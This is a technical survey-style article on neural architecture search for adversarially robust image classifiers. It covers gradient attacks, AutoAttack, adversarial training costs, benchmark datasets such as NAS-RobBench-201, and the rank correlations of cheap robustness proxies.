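# Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness: cheap robustness estimates and the designs they find

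## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and architecture search

Neural architecture search for adversarial robustness uses search algorithms to find neural networks whose design helps them withstand deliberately altered inputs. It combines two fields that developed separately: adversarial robustness, which studies how an attacker can make a network fail and how training can prevent it, and architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. Most experiments test image classifiers, usually on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.

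### Attacks within a perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly. A linear unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every one of *n* inputs by a small amount ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, so the change grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so shifts of 8/255 add up to a change of about 96*m*.

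The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to any pixel. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels in either direction. A perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest absolute entry of δ. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it means little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

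Most attacks use the network's own gradients. Training relies on a loss *L*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ tells the training algorithm how to lower it. The gradient with respect to the image *x* gives an attacker the opposite kind of help, since it shows for every pixel which direction of change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

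$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

One step is accurate only where the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

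The projection Π<sub>ε</sub> clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection keeps it there for the other three. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. The number in the attack's name is its number of steps, so PGD-7 takes seven.

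Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see whether it was missing much stronger attacks. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD measures robustness less reliably than that experiment suggested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. PGD's fixed step size suits some networks and fails on others. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident, and floating-point rounding may make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all of the network's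 output scores by a large constant, which makes the network appear robust without changing its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that still uses cross-entropy but adjusts its own step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, after which the attack resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR makes the same kind of search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. This compares the score of the true class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides the gap by the spread among the highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
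- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a wrong class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, observes the output scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein measured the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks in the order above. The combined figure was 44.04%, which is 0.24 percentage points below the lowest of the four, because different attacks succeed on different images. The attacks differed far more on another defence, whose accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in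 all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. Robust accuracies measured under PGD and AutoAttack are not interchangeable, even at the same budget.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst images that an attacker could make from them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

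$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. For each small batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. It then repeats these steps on the next batch with the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst perturbation. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. The formulation remains in use, and *Defense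 That Attacks* (2025) starts from the same objective.

Adversarial training has a large effect on robustness. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, compared two wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. The one given standard training had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD-20. The one trained with PGD-7 had a clean accuracy of 87.25% and a robust accuracy of 45.84%. Its clean accuracy was nearly eight points lower, and it still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

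Adversarial training also takes longer than standard training, and the difference can be worked out by counting passes through the network. Each weight update in standard training needs one forward-backward pass, which runs the batch forward through the layers to get the loss and then backward to get the gradient. In PGD-7 training, each of the seven attack steps needs its own forward-backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the image, and the weight update needs one more. That makes eight passes per update, or *k* + 1 for a *k*-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the ratio as *k*, which leaves out the final pass.

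The measured slowdown is a little less than the factor of eight. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, a ratio of about 6.9. The difference is probably partly because passes that only change the image can skip computing the gradients of the weights. Eight is a reasonable estimate for a single training step, but total training time also depends on the number of steps.

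### The parts of an architecture search

A network's architecture consists of its operations and the connections between them. Training sets the network's weights without changing its architecture. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of the field, describes search methods by three components. The search space is the set of architectures, called candidates, that a search may choose from. The search strategy determines which candidates to examine next, for instance by mutating good ones, as evolutionary methods do, or by following gradients. Candidate evaluation, which the survey calls performance estimation, gives each candidate a score.

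Evaluation takes most of the computing time. The direct method is to train each candidate fully and test it, but Gambella and colleagues consider this infeasible across a whole search, even for clean accuracy. For robustness, each training run takes around eight times as long, and the test also requires an attack. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are quick measurements that stand in for robust accuracy after full adversarial training. Some researchers train a supernet, one large network that contains all the candidates and lets them share weights.

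Most search spaces in this literature consist of cells. A cell is a small graph of operations that is repeated many times to form the full network, so the search only has to design the cell. In both spaces described below, the nodes are feature maps (the arrays of numbers that pass between layers), and each edge is an operation applied to one feature map in computing another.

The DARTS space is named after Differentiable Architecture Search, a gradient-based search method. Its cell has two input nodes, which receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node can receive an edge from each input node and each earlier intermediate node, which gives 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible edges. The cell's output joins the four intermediate feature maps. The operations available for each edge include convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels through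 learned weights; pooling, which summarises neighbouring pixels without weights; and a plain connection.

Researchers often alter the search space to suit their purpose. To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, limited the operations to a 3×3 separable convolution (which needs less computation than a standard one), an identity connection and no connection. They also let an edge carry both the convolution and the identity connection. Each edge then has four possible states, and the space still holds 4<sup>14</sup>, or about 268 million, cells, which is too many to train them all.

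*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a small search space in which researchers can compare search algorithms by looking up results instead of training networks. Candidates differ only in their cell, which has four nodes and an edge from each node to every later one, for six edges in total. Each edge takes one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes the feature map on unchanged, or zero, which removes the edge. Each node sums its inputs. The surrounding network has an initial convolution, three stacks of five identical cells with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and a classifier. A fixed block between stacks halves the feature map's width and height.

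Five operations on six edges give 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells, but many of these describe the same network. For example, if the third node's only outgoing edge uses the zero operation, nothing that enters the node can affect the output, so all 25 settings of its two incoming edges are equivalent. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) counts 6,466 distinct cells after removing the duplicates that the skip and zero operations create.

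In NAS-Bench-201, researchers can compare a search's result with the best architecture in the space, but every architecture is a variation on one small network. The DARTS space is far more varied, but researchers can only show that a search's result beats the architectures they chose to compare it with.

### Rank correlation

A proxy has to rank candidates correctly, but its actual values hardly matter. Researchers therefore judge proxies by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings of the candidates agree completely, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose five networks have the robust accuracies below after full adversarial training, and two proxies, P and Q, rank them as shown.

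| Network | Robust accuracy | True rank | Rank by P | Rank by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 47% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 45% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 41% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five networks form ten pairs, and P puts two of them in the wrong order (A with B, and A with C), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) for *n* networks without ties, where *d* is the difference between each network's two ranks. For P, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 6, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

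The same orderings thus give a tau of 0.6 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.7, so a tau from one paper cannot be compared directly with a Spearman coefficient from another. Proxy Q also scores 0.6 and 0.7, because it too puts two pairs in the wrong order, both at the lower end. Yet a search using Q would return A, the best network, while one using P would return B. Both coefficients weigh mistakes among poor candidates as heavily as mistakes among good ones, although a search only needs to find the good ones.

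### Where the two subjects meet

Mądry and colleagues noted that, once the permitted perturbations are fixed, the lowest adversarial loss that training can reach depends entirely on the architecture. They also found that some small networks classified well after standard training but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. A network's behaviour after standard training is thus an uncertain guide to its behaviour after adversarial training. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared robust accuracy under PGD after each kind of training for the 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 cells and found a Spearman correlation of only 0.382. The question for a robustness-aware search is therefore which architecture is the most robust after adversarial training.

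## Measuring a candidate's robustness directly, and what it costs

The most direct way to measure a candidate's robustness is to train it adversarially and then attack it. Wu and colleagues did this for all 6,466 distinct cells in NAS-Bench-201, so for this one search space researchers can look up the ranking that a proxy should reproduce.

### The full measurement

The procedure of Wu and colleagues has four steps:

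1. Train the candidate under attack. They used PGD-7 with a budget of 8/255 for 50 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.
2. Measure its clean accuracy on held-out images, which the network did not see in training.
3. Attack the same images to measure its robust accuracy. They ran FGSM and PGD-20 with budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The step size in PGD-20 was 2.5ε/20, which is 1/255 at the larger budget.
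4. Repeat the procedure with different random seeds, so that one lucky run does not decide a candidate's rank. They used three seeds.

When robustness is measured with PGD-20, training takes almost all of the compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and PGD-7 training needs eight forward-backward passes per image, so 50 epochs take 20 million passes. Running PGD-20 on the 10,000 test images takes about 200,000 passes, or 1% as many. AutoAttack needs much more compute. Square Attack, one of its four parts, uses all 5,000 of its queries on every image it fails to break, so a network that still classifies 4,000 test images correctly requires 20 million queries for that attack alone. Each query needs only a forward pass, which takes less compute than a forward-backward pass, but AutoAttack can still add substantially to the compute used for training.

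Even the full measurement has limited precision. If a network's true robust accuracy is 48%, the standard error from sampling 10,000 test images is √(0.48 × 0.52/10,000), or about half a percentage point. Extra seeds do not reduce this error, because every run uses the same images. Two candidates tend to fail on many of the same images, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one is better. A search should also choose its winner on different images from those used for the final test, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

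The result also depends on the training recipe. Fifty epochs is a short run, and Wu and colleagues chose a learning-rate schedule designed for fast convergence, so a candidate that learns slowly might rank higher after longer training.

### Combining clean and robust accuracy

A search has to rank the candidates, but each one has at least two measured accuracies, one on clean inputs and one under each attack. One option is to ignore clean accuracy, as Wu and colleagues do. They average a cell's accuracies under the different attacks and call the cell with the highest average optimal. On CIFAR-10, that cell has a clean accuracy of 79.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% under PGD-20 at 8/255.

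Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy is riskier. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this ratio but warns that an untrained network guessing at random scores 1, as if it were completely robust, because it is equally inaccurate on both sets of images. The paper therefore compares ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy.

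A weighted sum avoids that problem. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which concerns networks that process graphs instead of images, looks for the architecture α with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{ACC}_{val}(\alpha) + \lambda \mathcal{R}(\alpha)$$

Here ACC<sub>val</sub> is accuracy on validation images or graphs, 𝓡 is a measure of robustness, and λ is the weight given to robustness. One unit of robustness is worth λ units of accuracy, however robust the candidate already is.

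Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the harmonic robustness score, which is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy *C* and robust accuracy *R*:

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

They calculated it for networks that had received standard training on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. ResNet-18, a hand-designed network, had a clean accuracy of 93.48% and a robust accuracy of 24.27%, so its score is 2 × 93.48 × 24.27/(93.48 + 24.27) = 38.53. A network found by DARTS had a clean accuracy of 97.03% and a robust accuracy of 7.09%, which gives 13.21. Their arithmetic means, 58.88 and 52.06, are much closer together, because high clean accuracy can make up for near-total failure under attack in an arithmetic mean.

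The harmonic score gives more weight to robust accuracy, *R*, the lower it is relative to clean accuracy, *C*. A small gain in *R* raises the score (*C*/*R*)² times as much as an equal gain in *C*. This ratio is about 15 for ResNet-18 above and about 2.7 for the optimal cell in the adversarially trained dataset.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also give a weighted version:

$$\text{HRS}_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,CR}{\beta^2 C+R}$$

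Setting β = 1 gives the original score, and larger values bring the result closer to *R*. With β = 2, ResNet-18 scores 28.5 instead of 38.53. Another version penalises size by multiplying the harmonic score by the ratio of a baseline network's parameter count to that of the network under test. The penalty is so severe that if the baseline scores 60, no network with twice as many parameters can match it, because even perfect clean and robust accuracy would give it only 50.

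### Two datasets covering one search space

Jung and colleagues avoided training by attacking networks that were already trained. NAS-Bench-201 includes trained weights for its cells on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size but 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 classes of photographs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels). Each network had received 200 epochs of standard training. There are 6,466 distinct cells, each trained on all three image collections, for a total of 19,398 networks.

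They attacked every network with FGSM at 11 budgets and with PGD, APGD and Square Attack at seven budgets each, for 32 combinations in all. Most budgets lay between 0.1/255 and 8/255. For each combination they recorded the network's accuracy, its average confidence, and which classes it mistook for which. They also tested the CIFAR networks on images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

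The small budgets were necessary because networks with only standard training lose accuracy very quickly under attack. The best clean accuracy of any cell on CIFAR-10 was 94.68%. At a budget of only 1/255, the best accuracy was 69.24% under FGSM, 58.85% under PGD and 54.02% under APGD.

Wu and colleagues built the second dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, from the same cells and image collections, but trained every network adversarially from the start. With 6,466 cells, three image collections and three seeds, this required 58,194 training runs. Training and testing all the cells once on one collection took about 34 hours on 350 graphics processors, or 11,900 GPU-hours, which is about 1.84 GPU-hours per network. The whole dataset needed nine such rounds, or about 107,000 GPU-hours (nearly 4,500 GPU-days).

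At the NAS-RobBench-201 average of 1.84 GPU-hours per candidate, testing 1,000 candidates with a single seed would take about 77 GPU-days, and three seeds would triple that. The networks are also small, with 15 cells, and are trained for only 50 epochs. The usual protocol for a DARTS network, as Devaguptapu and colleagues describe it, has 20 cells and 600 epochs of standard training. Guo and colleagues defined a space of 268 million cells, and measuring all of them would take some 490 million GPU-hours even at the NAS-RobBench-201 average.

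Gambella and colleagues describe the adversarially trained dataset as a common evaluation framework for later work. Researchers can use it to test a proxy without training any networks. Previously, they could do this only with accuracies measured after standard training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset covers a small space of convolutional networks and leaves out vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They found that cells ranked similarly on all three image collections, so the ranking is not specific to CIFAR-10, although all three consist of very small images.

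### What the rank correlations imply for a cheap score

Because both datasets cover the same cells, Wu and colleagues could compare the rankings before and after the change of training method. The table gives their Spearman coefficients on CIFAR-10 between several measurements and PGD accuracy after adversarial training, which is the robust accuracy a search needs to estimate. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

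| Measurement | Training method | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Standard | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | Standard | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Standard | 0.382 |

The coefficient of 0.998 means that FGSM can replace PGD in the final test of adversarially trained networks with almost no effect on the overall ranking. This saves little computation, because FGSM needs one pass per test image instead of 20, which removes only about 190,000 passes from a measurement of more than 20 million. The coefficient also applies only to the attack used for testing. All of these networks were trained with PGD-7, so it is not evidence that a search could train them with FGSM instead.

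The same limit applies to the 0.985 correlation between clean and PGD accuracy. Skipping the attack on the test images saves only about 1% of the passes, because the network still needs adversarial training first. The correlation is more useful for deciding what a proxy needs to predict, since a method that could forecast clean accuracy after adversarial training would also rank networks well by robust accuracy across the whole space.

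Clean accuracy after standard training is a more practical proxy because it requires no attacks at any stage. In this comparison, it reduces computation by less than the usual factor of eight, because the standard networks trained for 200 epochs and the adversarial ones for 50. If every epoch covers all 50,000 images, standard training takes 10 million passes and adversarial training takes 20 million.

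The bottom two rows are more surprising, because attacking a network after standard training takes extra compute yet makes the ranking worse. FGSM lowers the coefficient from 0.970 to 0.937, and PGD lowers it to 0.382. On this evidence, a search with only enough compute for standard training should rank candidates by clean accuracy.

### Why a coefficient of 0.985 can mislead a search

All of these coefficients cover the whole search space, which includes many cells that nobody would want to use. In a separate check, Wu and colleagues grouped the cells by how many of their six edges the zero operation removes, and took the most robust cell from each group. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

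| Edges removed | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 48.26% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 47.98% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 47.11% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 44.42% |
| 4 | 53.20% | 31.91% |

A cell that has lost four of its six connections classifies poorly with or without an attack. Any reasonable measurement will rank it below the others, and many such easy comparisons push a rank correlation towards 1. This also raises the correlation for measurements unrelated to attacks. Accuracy on heavily JPEG-compressed images has a Spearman coefficient of 0.984 with PGD accuracy, almost the same as clean accuracy has. Much of the agreement probably reflects how well a cell can learn at all.

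A simple calculation shows how much disagreement a coefficient of 0.985 allows. Suppose a proxy ranks *n* cells perfectly except that it reverses the order of the best *m*. The squared rank differences then add up to *m*(*m*² − 1)/3, and Spearman's coefficient is

$$1-\frac{2m(m^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)} \approx 1-2\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^3$$

With *n* = 6,466, the coefficient is still 0.985 when *m* is about 1,265. This proxy would rank four-fifths of the space perfectly, but a search using it would return the cell that actually ranks 1,265th.

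The real disagreement between the clean and robust rankings is much milder than this, but it occurs among the best cells, where it matters. Wu and colleagues found that the two rankings match well among the weaker cells and diverge among the stronger ones, and they give this as a reason to search for robust accuracy directly. Some of the divergence may be chance, since the best cells differ by amounts close to the test's sampling error.

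Ranking the top cells in the wrong order also matters little if they are almost equally robust. When Wu and colleagues ran search algorithms on the dataset, local search guided by clean accuracy after adversarial training found cells whose PGD accuracy was on average only 0.4 points below the optimal cell's. In NAS-Bench-201, then, clean accuracy is good enough to find a nearly optimal cell but cannot reliably identify the best one. A search space whose best candidates differ more in robustness would be a harder test.

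### Why attacking networks after standard training misorders them

PGD accuracy after standard training is a poor guide partly because it is so low. Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% for a wide residual network at 8/255, and when many candidates score close to zero, small chance differences can determine their order. Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy under FGSM and PGD at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255. The best cell reached about 30% after standard training and about 60% after adversarial training.

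Useless networks can rank above accurate ones. If all three edges into a NAS-Bench-201 cell's last node carry the zero operation, the cell outputs only zeros and the network gives every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change that. By PGD accuracy, it would rank above a network that classifies 94% of clean images correctly but only 2% under PGD. The harmonic robustness score ranks them the same way, giving the useless network 10 and the accurate one about 3.9. Only one distinct cell is this extreme, but other weak cells may benefit similarly if their outputs respond little to the image.

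PGD is also a less reliable attack on these networks. Croce and Hein showed that the gradient of its usual loss vanishes when a network is very confident, and standard training tends to produce confident networks. Jung and colleagues ran a local search for the highest clean accuracy after standard training. At a budget of 1/255, the cells it found averaged 41.17% accuracy under PGD but only 18.74% under APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. A ranking by PGD accuracy therefore depends partly on how weak an attack PGD is on each network.

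Adversarially trained networks show much less of this problem. In the check on cells with missing edges, Wu and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which does not use gradients, at 3/255. For the cell with no edges removed, accuracy was 69.24% under PGD and 69.29% under Square Attack. Square Attack was stronger only on the cell with four edges removed, where accuracy was 45.28% under PGD and 44.27% under Square Attack.

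After standard training, networks can rank in opposite orders under different attacks. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested five hand-designed networks and five found by architecture search. The DARTS network beat ResNet-18 under FGSM at 8/255 (58.53% to 52.43%) but lost under PGD-10 (7.09% to 24.27%). Across all ten networks, the Spearman coefficient between FGSM and PGD accuracy works out to about −0.28. Ten networks are too few for a precise estimate, but Wu and colleagues also report a coefficient of only 0.487 across NAS-Bench-201 after standard training, compared with 0.998 after adversarial training. The hand-designed networks' PGD accuracies, between 20% and 26%, are suspiciously high compared with the 0.00% that Shafahi and colleagues measured at the same budget.

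The two training methods produce different networks from the same architecture, and a stronger attack would not change that. Standard training does not optimize for resistance to perturbations, so any resistance is a by-product. Adversarial training fits the network to a harder problem, and its success depends on whether the architecture has enough capacity. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks fail for lack of it. Capacity also improves clean accuracy, which would explain why clean accuracy after standard training predicts the final ranking much better than PGD accuracy does.

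### Whether adversarial training hides the role of architecture

Some researchers prefer to attack networks after standard training because they want to know what the architecture alone contributes to robustness. *NERO-Net* (2026), which evolves convolutional networks for robustness, argues that adversarial training makes this contribution hard to isolate. Devaguptapu and colleagues had earlier made a similar complaint about searches that train the whole search space under attack, and they studied whether architecture can provide robustness without adversarial training.

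The objection is somewhat convincing when two papers use different training recipes, because a gain may come from the recipe. It is less convincing for NAS-RobBench-201, where every cell received the same training, so consistent differences across seeds must come from the cells. The dataset cannot separate an architecture's effect on robustness from its effect on learning in general, but someone choosing a network to train adversarially needs only the combined effect. For a network that will receive only standard training, Jung and colleagues' data are more relevant, although the accuracies they report at 8/255 are too low for those networks to offer much protection.

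*NERO-Net* also points out that the dataset of standard-trained networks is useful only to methods that adopt its cell-based space and fixed set of operations. The same restriction applies to NAS-RobBench-201, so the coefficient of 0.970 may not hold in other search spaces. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) argues that adversarial training may suit different architectures from standard training, and that search spaces designed for standard training therefore limit how robust their best candidates can be. Within NAS-Bench-201, the high coefficient suggests that largely the same cells do well under both kinds of training. But cells built from other operations, or networks with another overall layout, could still be more robust than anything in that space.

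## Weaker attacks, less data and shorter training

The computation needed to train a candidate adversarially is roughly a product of four quantities:

$$\text{cost} \approx E \times N \times (k+1) \times c$$

*E* is the number of epochs, *N* the number of training images, *k* the number of attack steps, and *c* the computation in one forward-backward pass, which depends on the size of the images and of the network. The total is proportional to *E*, *N*, *c* and *k* + 1, so reductions in them multiply. Each network in NAS-RobBench-201 took 1.84 GPU-hours to train with PGD-7 for 50 epochs. With a single attack step (two passes per image instead of eight), five epochs and a fifth of the images, the training time would fall by a factor of 4 × 10 × 5 = 200, to about 33 GPU-seconds.

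The saving is worthwhile only if the candidates keep their order, and each shortcut can disturb that order in its own way.

### Fewer attack steps

Cutting PGD-7 to PGD-3 halves the passes per image, from eight to four. Using PGD-3 in a search relies on the assumption that architectures that learn best against a weak attack also learn best against a strong one. NAS-RobBench-201 cannot be used to test this assumption, because Wu and colleagues trained every network with PGD-7. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) comes closer to testing it, using results from methods that need less compute, such as FGSM training, to guide the tuning of robust models. However, it ranks training settings, not architectures.

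An attack with fewer steps also needs larger ones. To reach the edge of an 8/255 budget in two steps, the step size must be at least 4/255. Large steps bring a risk that is most severe in single-step attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on single-step attacks can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training rather than to the training images. In that paper, a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 collapsed around epoch 13. Its accuracy under PGD-10 dropped abruptly, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The same happened with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool. Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from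 a random point, but networks trained this way can still collapse at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows one collapsing at epoch 9 with a budget of 16/255.

The collapse is possible because FGSM tests only one perturbation of each image at a time. A network can lower its training loss by classifying that one point correctly, even if it fails at points closer to the original image. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that as the FGSM step grows, the network's probability for the correct class first falls and then rises, which suggests that the network has learned to recognise large FGSM perturbations and infer the class from them. Pruning, which removes part of a network, provided further evidence. It cut a collapsed network's FGSM accuracy by 92.4% and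 its clean accuracy by only 10.4%, whereas a network that had not collapsed lost similar amounts of both.

In Lin's account, the process reinforces itself because training on perturbations that no longer mislead the network distorts its decision boundary, which produces more such perturbations.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that collapse is more likely with larger steps and with training images that have large gradients. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues caused collapse by modifying the images in ordinary datasets, but they describe the mechanism as poorly understood.

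For a search, the most important condition is the architecture. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting*, a wide residual network collapsed earlier than ResNet-18. *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposes a countermeasure, which had to be stronger for wider networks. The paper suggests that a large weight update may do more damage in a network with more filters.

This collapse could mislead a search. A search that scores candidates by FGSM accuracy may prefer collapsed networks, because collapse raises that accuracy. If it uses PGD accuracy instead, collapsed networks rank at the bottom, including some that PGD-7 training would have made robust. Wide networks would be affected most, even though the wide network in *ZeroGrad* was more robust than the narrower one when the countermeasure was used.

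A search can detect catastrophic overfitting with little extra computation. One epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 takes 100,000 passes, and running PGD-10 on 500 held-out images adds 5,000, or 5%. The search could then retrain any collapsed candidate with more attack steps instead of discarding it.

### Fewer epochs and fewer images

Stopping every candidate early saves computation in proportion to the epochs removed, but it assumes that slow learners will not later overtake fast ones. Under standard training, candidates can be close to their final order within a few epochs. *Q-PhotoNAS* (2026), which searches for hybrid quantum networks, measured the Spearman correlation between early and final rankings. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was already 0.859 at epoch 2. On a smaller digit collection, it was 0.758 at epoch 4 and 0.950 at epoch 5. However, both tasks are easy,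 and neither experiment involved an attack.

Agreement is much harder to achieve among candidates of similar quality. Suppose a short run's score equals a candidate's final accuracy plus independent noise. If *S* is the variance of the final accuracies divided by the variance of the noise, the correlation between the two is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{S}{1+S}}$$

*Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) illustrates the effect. It trained the 20 best architectures generated by each of three language models for 50 epochs and compared the results with a low-compute proxy. For DeepSeek's architectures, *S* was about 0.011, which gives a predicted correlation of 0.10 under the formula above. The measured correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. For Mistral's, *S* was about 0.33 and the correlation was highly significant. But Mistral's 20 architectures were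 spread over three image datasets, so some of that correlation may only reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets.

Short training is therefore better for removing bad candidates than for choosing among good ones. Successive halving trains all the candidates briefly, keeps the better half, trains those for longer, and repeats. Starting with 64 candidates, a search could train them all for 2 epochs, then bring the best 32 up to 4 epochs, the best 16 to 8, the best 8 to 16, the best 4 to 32 and the best 2 to 50. That takes 420 epochs, compared with 3,200 for training all 64 fully. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, combine evaluations that need little compute with ones that need more in an evolutionary search. A search can also fine-tune each candidate briefly from a supernet's weights,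 as Guo and colleagues do.

Reducing the number of training images saves as much computation as reducing the number of epochs by the same fraction. The ranking of architectures then depends on which images are kept. Under single-step training, the risk of collapse does too, because images with large gradients make collapse more likely. Using fewer test images saves little computation and adds noise. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the standard error roughly triples, to 1.6 percentage points for a network with 48% robust accuracy.

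No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how training for fewer epochs or on fewer images changes the ranking of architectures by robust accuracy. Results from standard training may overstate how well these shortcuts preserve the ranking, because adversarial training is a harder problem and networks may take longer to approach their final accuracy.

### Anti-Bandit NAS

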